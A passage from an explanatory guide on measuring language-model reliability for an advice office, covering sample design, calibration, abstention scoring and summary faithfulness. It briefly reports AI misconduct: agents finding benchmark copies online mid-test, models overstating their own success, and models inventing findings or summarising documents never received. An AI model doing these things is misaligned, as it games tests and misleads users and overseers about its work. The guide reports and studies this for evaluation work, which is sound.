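Here m is the number of tests per case. With 200 cases, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 2,000 runs therefore carry as much information about the average failure rate as about 540 independent runs (2,000/3.7). However many times those 200 cases are run, the results can't carry more information than about 667 independent runs (200/0.3). With the same correlation, the office's 480 answers about 40 claims carry as much information as about 112 independent answers.

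The correlation varies greatly between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates school maths problems by changing the details in templates. The correlation was about 0.74 for problems from the same template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. An interval meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only about half the time when it ignored the templates.

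On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects provided only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random.

### Dividing a budget between cases and runs

If every test takes the same effort, running each case once gives the best estimate of the average failure rate. In practice, adding a new case often takes more work than rerunning an old one, because someone has to find a document and write down what a good summary must contain.

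Suppose preparing a case takes a caseworker 20 minutes, judging each run takes 2 minutes, and the office has 40 hours. If the correlation is 0.3, the office could divide the time in these ways.

| Runs per case | Cases | Total runs | Worth in independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 154 |
| 5 | 80 | 400 | 182 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 162 |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 119 |

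Five runs per case is the best of these options. In general, the best number is close to √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where C is the cost of preparing a case and c is the cost of each run. Here it is √(10 × 0.7/0.3), or about 4.8. If the office already had plenty of prepared cases, it would do better to run each one once, unless it also wanted to measure pass^4, which requires at least four runs of each case.

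Two tasks with the same failure rate can need different test plans. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In one set, the models answered questions about small tables. Their results were fairly consistent on each question but varied a lot between questions, so testing more questions would help most. In the other, the models judged whether arguments were valid. Their results varied more from run to run on the same question, so repeating each question would help more than it would for the table questions.

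An office can estimate the correlation from its earlier tests. On SWE-bench, Qiu found that results from three earlier systems were usually enough to plan a test of another. For an office with no earlier results, Qiu recommends a pilot test with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeating tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences in accuracy between questions. For example, a model that used to get one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may now always get the first right and never the second.

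### Where the statistical guidance disagrees

Miller recommends the textbook standard error for large tests, with an adjustment when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this adjustment made the standard error three times larger. The full set therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook method for tests with thousands of questions, but recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for smaller ones. The Wilson interval is the safer default for an office because it is nearly as easy to calculate as the textbook one and still works when failures are rare.

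The disagreement matters more for grouped questions. Miller's adjustment estimates the differences between groups from the test itself, which is difficult with only a few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that it gave unreliable intervals on small tests. They prefer a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates a success rate for each group and an overall rate together. In their simulations, it was the only method that worked at every sample size. HiBayES, a 2025 framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, also uses hierarchical models.

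Those simulations favoured the Bayesian methods because the researchers generated the data from the same assumptions that the methods used. When they generated the data differently, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the textbook ones.

Qiu instead estimates the correlation from other tests and multiplies the width of an ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On tests concentrated in a few templates or projects, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. Intervals from a method that used only the test itself contained it 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. Qiu's correction worked for pass@1 but not for pass@16, so an office should check it before applying it to measures of repeated success.

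Researchers have not settled whether to use Bayesian methods in general. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) chooses non-Bayesian ones, though it concedes that one of its recommendations supports the Bayesian side. It also argues that giving no interval is far riskier than picking the wrong method. For the office's 8 failures in 200, the choice makes little difference, because a Bayesian interval with a neutral starting assumption is almost identical to Wilson's.

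Choosing which cases the result should cover is more important. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at NIST distinguish benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all questions like them. The office needs to know generalized accuracy to predict next month's failures. Running the same 200 summaries many more times would leave considerable doubt about that, even though it would eventually measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly.

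*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding runs until the interval is narrow enough, but more runs can give a precise score for 30 exam questions without showing how the model would do on other questions.

Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models to estimate generalized accuracy. This method often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods on data from 22 language models, but it depends on more assumptions. A small office can do nearly as well by testing many separate cases and using the Wilson interval.

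To compare two models, an assessor should test both on the same cases, so that differences in their difficulty largely cancel out. Suppose one model fails on 4% of summaries and another on 2%. If their failures are unrelated, a test needs about 1,100 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the better model fails only where the other also fails, about 400 are enough. These rough figures come from Miller's formula for the number of cases a test needs.

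*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves the number of items and trials to the assessor. It recommends balancing statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, against the budget.

### Predicting success on untested tasks

An interval for summaries gives no information about letters, so to predict results on a new task, an assessor needs to know what it has in common with the tasks she has tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called ADeLe, which rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.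 Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model, they trained a small prediction program on the ratings, a score for how hard each answer was to guess, and the model's results. The program estimates the model's chance of answering a new question correctly.

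They measured the predictions with a statistic called AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table compares ADeLe with a language model that the researchers trained to predict success from the text of the question. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

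| Questions | ADeLe, average | Trained language model, average | ADeLe for GPT-4o | ADeLe for OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

ADeLe's advantage and its loss of accuracy are both clearest on unfamiliar benchmarks, where it ranks a wrong answer above a right one about a quarter of the time. It does worse for reasoning models such as o1 than for GPT-4o, which is a concern because many recent models are reasoning models.

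*ADeLe*, Microsoft's article about the research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This probably refers to GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not the share of predictions that were right. That score was also measured on new questions within familiar tasks.

The estimated chances of success were off by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks, 2 for unfamiliar tasks and 4 for unfamiliar benchmarks. An error of 4 points matters little when a model fails a third of the time, but it is too large for an office that needs to tell a 2% failure rate from a 6% one.

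The 2025 study covered only text and included few very hard questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more varied set of questions would improve predictions for unfamiliar tasks. The ADeLe Team acknowledges in a 2026 note that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version. The predictions are also for single answers to benchmark questions, so they may not apply to writing a long letter or succeeding repeatedly.

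The scales can still help an office decide what to test. If the claims it has tested all need one step of legal reasoning and a new kind of claim needs four, the old failure rate is a poor guide to the new claims. ADeLe could help rank new uses by risk, but the office would still have to test each one before relying on it.

### Leaked test items

A model's training text can include published test questions and their answers, so the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. ADeLe includes a scale for how unusual a question is, partly because common questions are more likely to have appeared in training.

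Suppose a model wrongly checks 12% of the claims that are new to it. If 40% of the claims in a test were in its training data and it gets all of those right, the test will show a failure rate of 0.6 × 12%, or 7.2%. A larger test with the same share of claims from the training data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that training on a benchmark's format, as well as its contents, can raise scores, and recommends keeping questions or answers private. In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme that uses datasets model developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

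Leaks can also happen during a test, as when the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested found copies of the benchmark online.

An advice office can write test cases from its own recent files, with personal details removed, and check that its provider will not train on them. It can also compare the model's failure rate on older public questions with its rate on new ones of similar difficulty. A much lower rate on the public questions suggests that the model saw them in training.

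An office can also spoil its own test even if no test cases leak into the model's training data. If it keeps rewriting its instructions until the model passes the same 200 summaries, the final score will probably be better than the model's performance on new documents. It should set some cases aside until the instructions are final. All variants of a case should stay in the same group, because a reworded copy of a case used for tuning is not a new case.

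## Test whether the model's confidence points to its errors

At a failure rate of 12%, the advice office can expect about 12 wrong answers among its 100 claim checks each month, but it doesn't know which ones. The model's confidence, meaning a number attached to each answer and not an assertive tone, might help to find them. If all 12 were among the 30 answers with the lowest confidence, caseworkers could check those 30 and use the other 70. If the model were equally confident in all 100, they would have to check everything or accept the errors.

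### Ways to measure confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was right. This works with any product, but the model generates the probability as text, so the wording of the request may affect it. For longer tasks, *Blind Spots* (2026) averages five estimates that the model gives before it starts work.

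An assessor can also read token probabilities. If an answer has to begin with "true" or "false", the probability the model assigns to that word measures its confidence. This works less well for longer answers, because the model splits the probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Many companies also keep these probabilities private.

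Comparing several sampled answers avoids both problems. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, used software to group them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. This method takes 50 times as many runs as asking once, and it doesn't detect mistakes the model makes consistently. The office's model got the claim about lodgers wrong in all 12 runs, so its confidence by this measure was 100%.

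### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions about housing law and gives each answer a confidence of either 90% or 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, with each group of answers weighted by its size. Here it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 percentage points. When confidence can take any value, the assessor must first sort answers into confidence bands, and the result depends partly on the bands she picks.

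Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This is the AUROC statistic from the ADeLe study, and guessing would score 0.5. The 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones make 1,875 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 816 pairs and 843 are tied, so discrimination is (816 + 843/2) / 1,875, or 0.66.

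If the office accepts only the answers with 90% confidence, its error rate falls from 25% to 15%, and it covers 60% of the questions. Another model might get the same 75 answers right but have 75% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error would be 0, which is better than the first model's, but its discrimination would be 0.5, so its confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to check.

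The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.174 and the one that always states 75% scores 0.188. If an answer has a chance q of being right, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so a model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating. However, the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% scores about 0.01 with no discrimination.

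Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. The office could read "90%" as 85%, but relabelling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same figure. The office should also allow for chance. The Wilson interval for the error rate is 8% to 26% in the high-confidence group and 26% to 55% in the other, so there were barely enough tests to establish even this clear difference.

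*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the error rates of two methods for deciding when a model should decline to answer. It measures both at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), because a method could otherwise look better just by answering fewer questions.

### Why common scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests discourage abstention, which means declining to answer instead of guessing. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

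In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out one it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that after this stage the model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

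Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who uses these benchmarks to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses.

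Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is above t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 75% as 2.)

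With a threshold of 75%, the first model in the housing example would answer only the 60 questions on which it has 90% confidence and score 51 − 9 × 3 = 24. If it answered all 100, it would score 75 − 25 × 3 = 0. The model that always states 75% would score 0 whether it answered every question or none.

Calibration also matters under this rule. At a threshold of 88%, the penalty for a wrong answer is about 7.3 points. The first model would still answer the 60 questions because its stated confidence is 90%. But only 85% of those answers are right, so it would lose 15 points overall.

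Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four models with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions did not mention scoring, this method lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it even though it reduces errors. When the questions included a stated penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question and also helped the other three models. Without the method, all four models were so overconfident that they would have scored higher at penalties of 3 and 9 points by answering nothing.

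### Objections to the remedy

People rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could do well on these tests and still guess in ordinary use. An office can put a threshold in its standing instructions, but the model may not follow it closely. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train models to follow stated thresholds did not produce distinct behaviour at each one, and proposes a training method meant to fix this.

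Rewarding abstention might also teach models to withhold answers they would have got right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) presents this as a dilemma, since training only on right answers forces models to guess. But the proposed scoring discourages needless abstention. At a threshold of 75%, a model that withholds an answer with a 90% chance of being right gives up 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average.

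Scoring is only one possible cause of hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists others, including human raters' preference for answers that agree with them. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, though the proof does not rule out a model that abstains when it would be wrong. OpenAI accepts in *Why language models hallucinate* that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

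Some evidence suggests that training rewards affect calibration. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training with suitable rewards gave small models calibration comparable to that of leading ones. Among several leading models, higher accuracy did not go with better calibration. Poor calibration therefore has causes besides lack of knowledge.

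Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also doesn't show how much harm each error does. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. The office could set a higher confidence threshold for court deadlines than for the spelling of a letting agent's name.

### Recent results by task

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private questions to 15 models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Random guessing with 25% confidence would score 0.188, and five of the models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was also the most accurate, at 82.7%. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its confidence must have contained some information about which answers were wrong.

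Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on calculations. The worst one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident about physical situations and the exact words of well-known books. The best-calibrated models were underconfident on questions meant to be unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Their stated confidence on these was usually 25%, but they were right more often than that, perhaps because the answer options contained clues.

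Models do much worse at predicting whether they will succeed at long or very difficult tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematical conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance on each. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked the same models to review the finished code.

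| Task | Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |
| Programming | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Programming | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates for the conjectures were far too high but still useful for ranking them. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the discrimination figure is uncertain.

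The coding agents' estimates were much less useful. For all three models, estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after seeing the code, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassured the reviewer. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs first cut calibration error from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence about equally in good and bad code. Rescaling that model's original estimates reduced its calibration error to 1 point, but rescaling cannot make the estimates better at ranking good code above bad.

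These agents are several generations old, but Rabanser and colleagues also found that newer agents were no better at identifying their own wrong answers on GAIA. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents overestimated their own scores on average. Giving them more information about the task reduced this error, but more reasoning made almost no difference.

A newer model can abstain less often than an older one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when it could not look up the answers to factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same.

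Abstention also depends on what is wrong with the request. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on photographs and instructions for a robot. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that was not there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could refer to more than one object. An office should therefore test the model on claims with no tenancy agreement in the prompt and on claims with two.

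### How training changes confidence

After the first stage of training, models are often well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found this for nearly all the models they tested at that stage, as long as the models answered without writing out their reasoning first. They suggest this is because training tends to make easy improvements to a model's predictions. If a model were 70% confident in a set of answers of which only 60% were right, slightly lowering the probability of those answers would be such an improvement.

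Training for conversation often removes this pressure. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a model was better calibrated in its original form, and after training to imitate example answers, than after further training on people's preferences between answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Pasting the answer into a new chat and asking for a confidence figure there may therefore produce a lower figure.

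The evidence on whether reasoning improves calibration is mixed. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics, rewarding it only for right answers. The model's calibration error fell from 16.9 to 13.2 points on competition problems but rose from 21.8 to 27.2 on science questions, which it was not trained on. A method that also took confidence into account cut the error on the competition problems to 5.6 points without raising it on the science questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also improved calibration by rewarding it during training, so reasoning training need not make calibration worse.

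Reasoning can also make a model underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had models from the first stage reason through school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled answers differed from it.

The effect on abstention is more consistently bad. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 sets of questions, found that reasoning training made models more accurate but worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar problem in reasoning models compared with versions trained only to follow instructions. In the robot tests, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort also reduced abstention. A likely cause is that developers train reasoning models mainly on problems that have a solution.

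A small change to the prompt may help. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a two-sentence instruction permitting abstention markedly changed when reasoning models abstained, although the instruction contained no new facts or hints.

### Testing confidence in the advice office

The office could add such an instruction, ask for a confidence figure with each answer, and test the model on 200 claims. It should leave the tenancy agreement out of some prompts to see whether the model abstains, and include it in others to see whether it abstains needlessly. The office can use half the claims to choose a cut-off above which caseworkers need not check answers, and the other half to measure the failure rate above that cut-off.

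At a 12% failure rate, 200 claims will produce only about 24 errors, which is too few to estimate discrimination precisely. Adding more hard claims would produce more errors, as long as the office weights the results to match its real work. The office also needs enough answers above the cut-off, since nobody will check those later. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of them are wrong would take about 150 such answers with no errors. The office should repeat the test for each task, because a model whose confidence is informative about calculations may be badly overconfident about the wording of a document.

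## Assess summarising

A summary can contain a statement that the source does not support, leave out something that changes the meaning, or state a broader conclusion than the source allows. A model can also write a summary of a document it never received. For each failure, the table gives an example from the advice office and a test.

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | The landlord's letter gives no reason for the eviction, but the summary states that he wants to sell | Split the summary into claims and check each one against the letter |
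| Omission | The summary gives the date of a court hearing but not the earlier deadline for filing a defence | List the required points in advance and look for each one |
| Overgeneralisation | A tribunal ruled against one landlord's cleaning fee, and the summary states that cleaning fees are unlawful | Compare whom, what and when each conclusion covers, and how certain it is |
| Missing document | The upload failed, and the model summarises a typical eviction letter | Send requests with the document removed |

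### Why readers miss invented findings

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise a research paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups and studied the poems to learn what the participants thought about environmental change. They did not study memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper.

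The summary was well written, and a precise figure makes a sentence look as if someone has checked it. Illingworth writes that he could not have spotted the error in a summary of someone else's paper. A caseworker who uses summaries to avoid reading long documents is always in that position, so the office cannot estimate how often summaries are wrong by counting the bad ones that caseworkers report. To estimate that, someone has to compare summaries with their sources.

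Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the paper or only its title. If he gave only the title, the model had nothing to summarise, and supplying the paper would fix the problem.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

To find unsupported statements, an assessor splits the summary into short claims and looks for a passage in the source that supports each one. The assessor then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or absent. For example, the sentence "The landlord gave notice on 3 November because the tenant owes £460" contains four claims: that the landlord gave notice, that he did so on 3 November, that the tenant owes £460, and that the debt was his reason. If the source confirms the date and the debt but gives no reason for the notice, the fourth claim is absent.

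Carelessly splitting a summary into claims can hide errors or create them. An assessor who overlooks the word "because" will miss an invented reason. If the summary reads "the landlord alleges that she owes £460", the claim to check is that he alleges it, not that she owes the money.

A summary may include claims that are true but absent from the source. For example, a model might correctly add that the tenant can challenge the notice in court. The office should probably still count this as a failure, because a caseworker would assume the claim came from the letter. If background law would be useful, the model can put it under a separate heading.

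Language models can both split a text into claims and check them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using the model o3 to list the factual claims in long answers. Other runs of o3 then searched the web to check the claims in batches of ten, marking each as true, false or unsure. A model judging a summary should check the claims against the source document instead of the web.

In a separate test on ordinary ChatGPT requests, people agreed with OpenAI's model judge on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. But the people assessed only claims the judge had extracted, so the test could not be used to find claims the judge had missed.

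### From claims to whole summaries

Suppose each summary contains 12 claims, the source supports each claim 99% of the time, and errors are independent. Then 0.99¹², or 89%, of summaries have no unsupported claims, and 11% have at least one. For 96% of summaries to have no unsupported claims, the source would have to support each claim about 99.7% of the time.

Errors may also cluster. If 99% of claims are supported, 100 such summaries contain 12 unsupported claims on average. Those 12 could all be in one summary, perhaps because of a garbled scan, or each in a different one. Between 1% and 12% of summaries could therefore fail, so the office should report the failure rate per summary.

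### Listing the required points

Checking the claims in a summary cannot detect omissions, because it only covers what the summary says. A summary that said only "The landlord has written to the tenant about her flat" would get a perfect score.

To catch omissions, a caseworker should read the document and list the points a good summary must include before she sees the model's summary, which could influence her view of what matters. For a letter from a court, the list might include the hearing date, the deadline for a defence and the sum claimed. Each point should include its conditions, so "the tenant can stay if she pays £460 by 12 January" should not be shortened to "the tenant can stay".

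This method favours long summaries, since a copy of the whole letter would include every point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same problem with HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria. OpenAI now deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. On the version of the test for clinicians, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 62.4 and GPT-6 Sol scored 59.5 before this adjustment. GPT-6 Sol's answers were less than half as long, and after the adjustment it scored 60.8 to GPT-5.6 Terra's 57.7. The office could avoid this problem by setting a word limit for summaries.

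### Conclusions that go too far

A summary can get the subject and result right but drop the limits on a conclusion. In one clinical trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model Llama 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. A hurried assessor might accept that claim, so she should check separately whether each conclusion is broader than the source's.

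In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things instead of those studied, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. They then looked for summaries that drew a broad conclusion where the original had not.

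The table gives the number of such summaries for 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so the maximum was 80. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test every model with both requests.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
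| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table that received both requests, except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, but they did not test this. Illingworth cites a 2026 study of six models and 100 articles in which added instructions reduced a related error, reporting a correlation as a cause. The wording of an instruction therefore seems to matter, so an office should test its own instructions before assuming they help. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

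Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The models had 4.85 times the odds of drawing a broad conclusion, with a 95% interval of 3.06 to 7.70. The difference in likelihood is smaller than the difference in odds. If the experts drew broad conclusions in 20% of their summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 55%, or 2.7 times as often.

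The measure is strict. One summary counted as broader than the original because it stated that coffee "does not" significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat, where the original had "did not". Many readers would see little difference. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad conclusions are sometimes justified, but they used the original wording as the standard and did not assess whether the evidence supported a broader claim.

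All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models. But the newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones, so later releases may not have solved the problem.

### What faithfulness leaderboards measure

A faithfulness leaderboard ranks models by how often their output stays within a supplied source. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported statements, runs a well-known one for summaries. It asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 private articles, using only the passage, drawing no inferences and writing no more than 20% of the original length. Vectara's detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals do not count, but Vectara reports how often each model answers.

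An earlier version of Vectara's hallucination leaderboard used 1,000 articles, and the leading models' scores had become too close to distinguish. The current version adds longer and harder texts, including technical manuals and articles of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), and hallucination rates are much higher. When Vectara introduced this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are no longer a guide to choosing one.

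Rates generally rose with article length and were higher for complex texts than for simple ones. They also differed across subjects, including law and medicine. A low rate on short news stories would therefore be weak evidence of a low rate on a 60-page lease.

Vectara's rate does not count omissions, so a vague summary could score well. FACTS Grounding, a 2024 benchmark from Google DeepMind, partly addresses this. It uses language models as judges, which first reject answers that do not adequately address the request, then check whether the supplied document supports the remaining answers. An answer can still pass even if it leaves out a detail that matters to a particular reader.

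Vectara's announcement gives no error rates for its detector. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of accurate summaries, about nine-tenths of the flags that gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite its 3.3% rate would be false alarms. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested popular detectors on answers based on supplied documents, some of them very long. They found that the detectors had ample room for improvement and that a basic model judge was competitive with the more specialised methods.

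### Long documents

Two 2026 studies tested models on long documents by asking questions instead of requesting summaries. Some were trap questions about things the documents did not contain, so any substantive answer had to be made up.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios* (2026) gave 35 models 32,000 tokens of text. Even at each model's best temperature, 17 of them invented answers to more than a quarter of the trap questions, and only 7 did so for less than 10%. The best model, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.2% of the questions at that length and 3.2% at 128,000 tokens. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also found that most models invented more answers when given more text. In the worst case, a small model, Granite 4 Tiny, invented answers to 96.3% of the questions at 128,000 tokens.

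A summary request contains no trap question, so these rates do not predict how often a model adds something false to a summary. But they suggest that an office should include its longest documents in the test and report the failure rate for those documents separately. Length did not affect every model in the same way, and a few made up less when given more text.

### Summaries of documents that never arrived

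A document can fail to reach the model without warning to the user. An essay by the model Claude, published in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), lists common causes: an upload fails, a scan contains a picture of a page but no text, software cuts off a long file, or a link leads to a login page. The model can still write a plausible summary from the request, the file name and what it learned in training.

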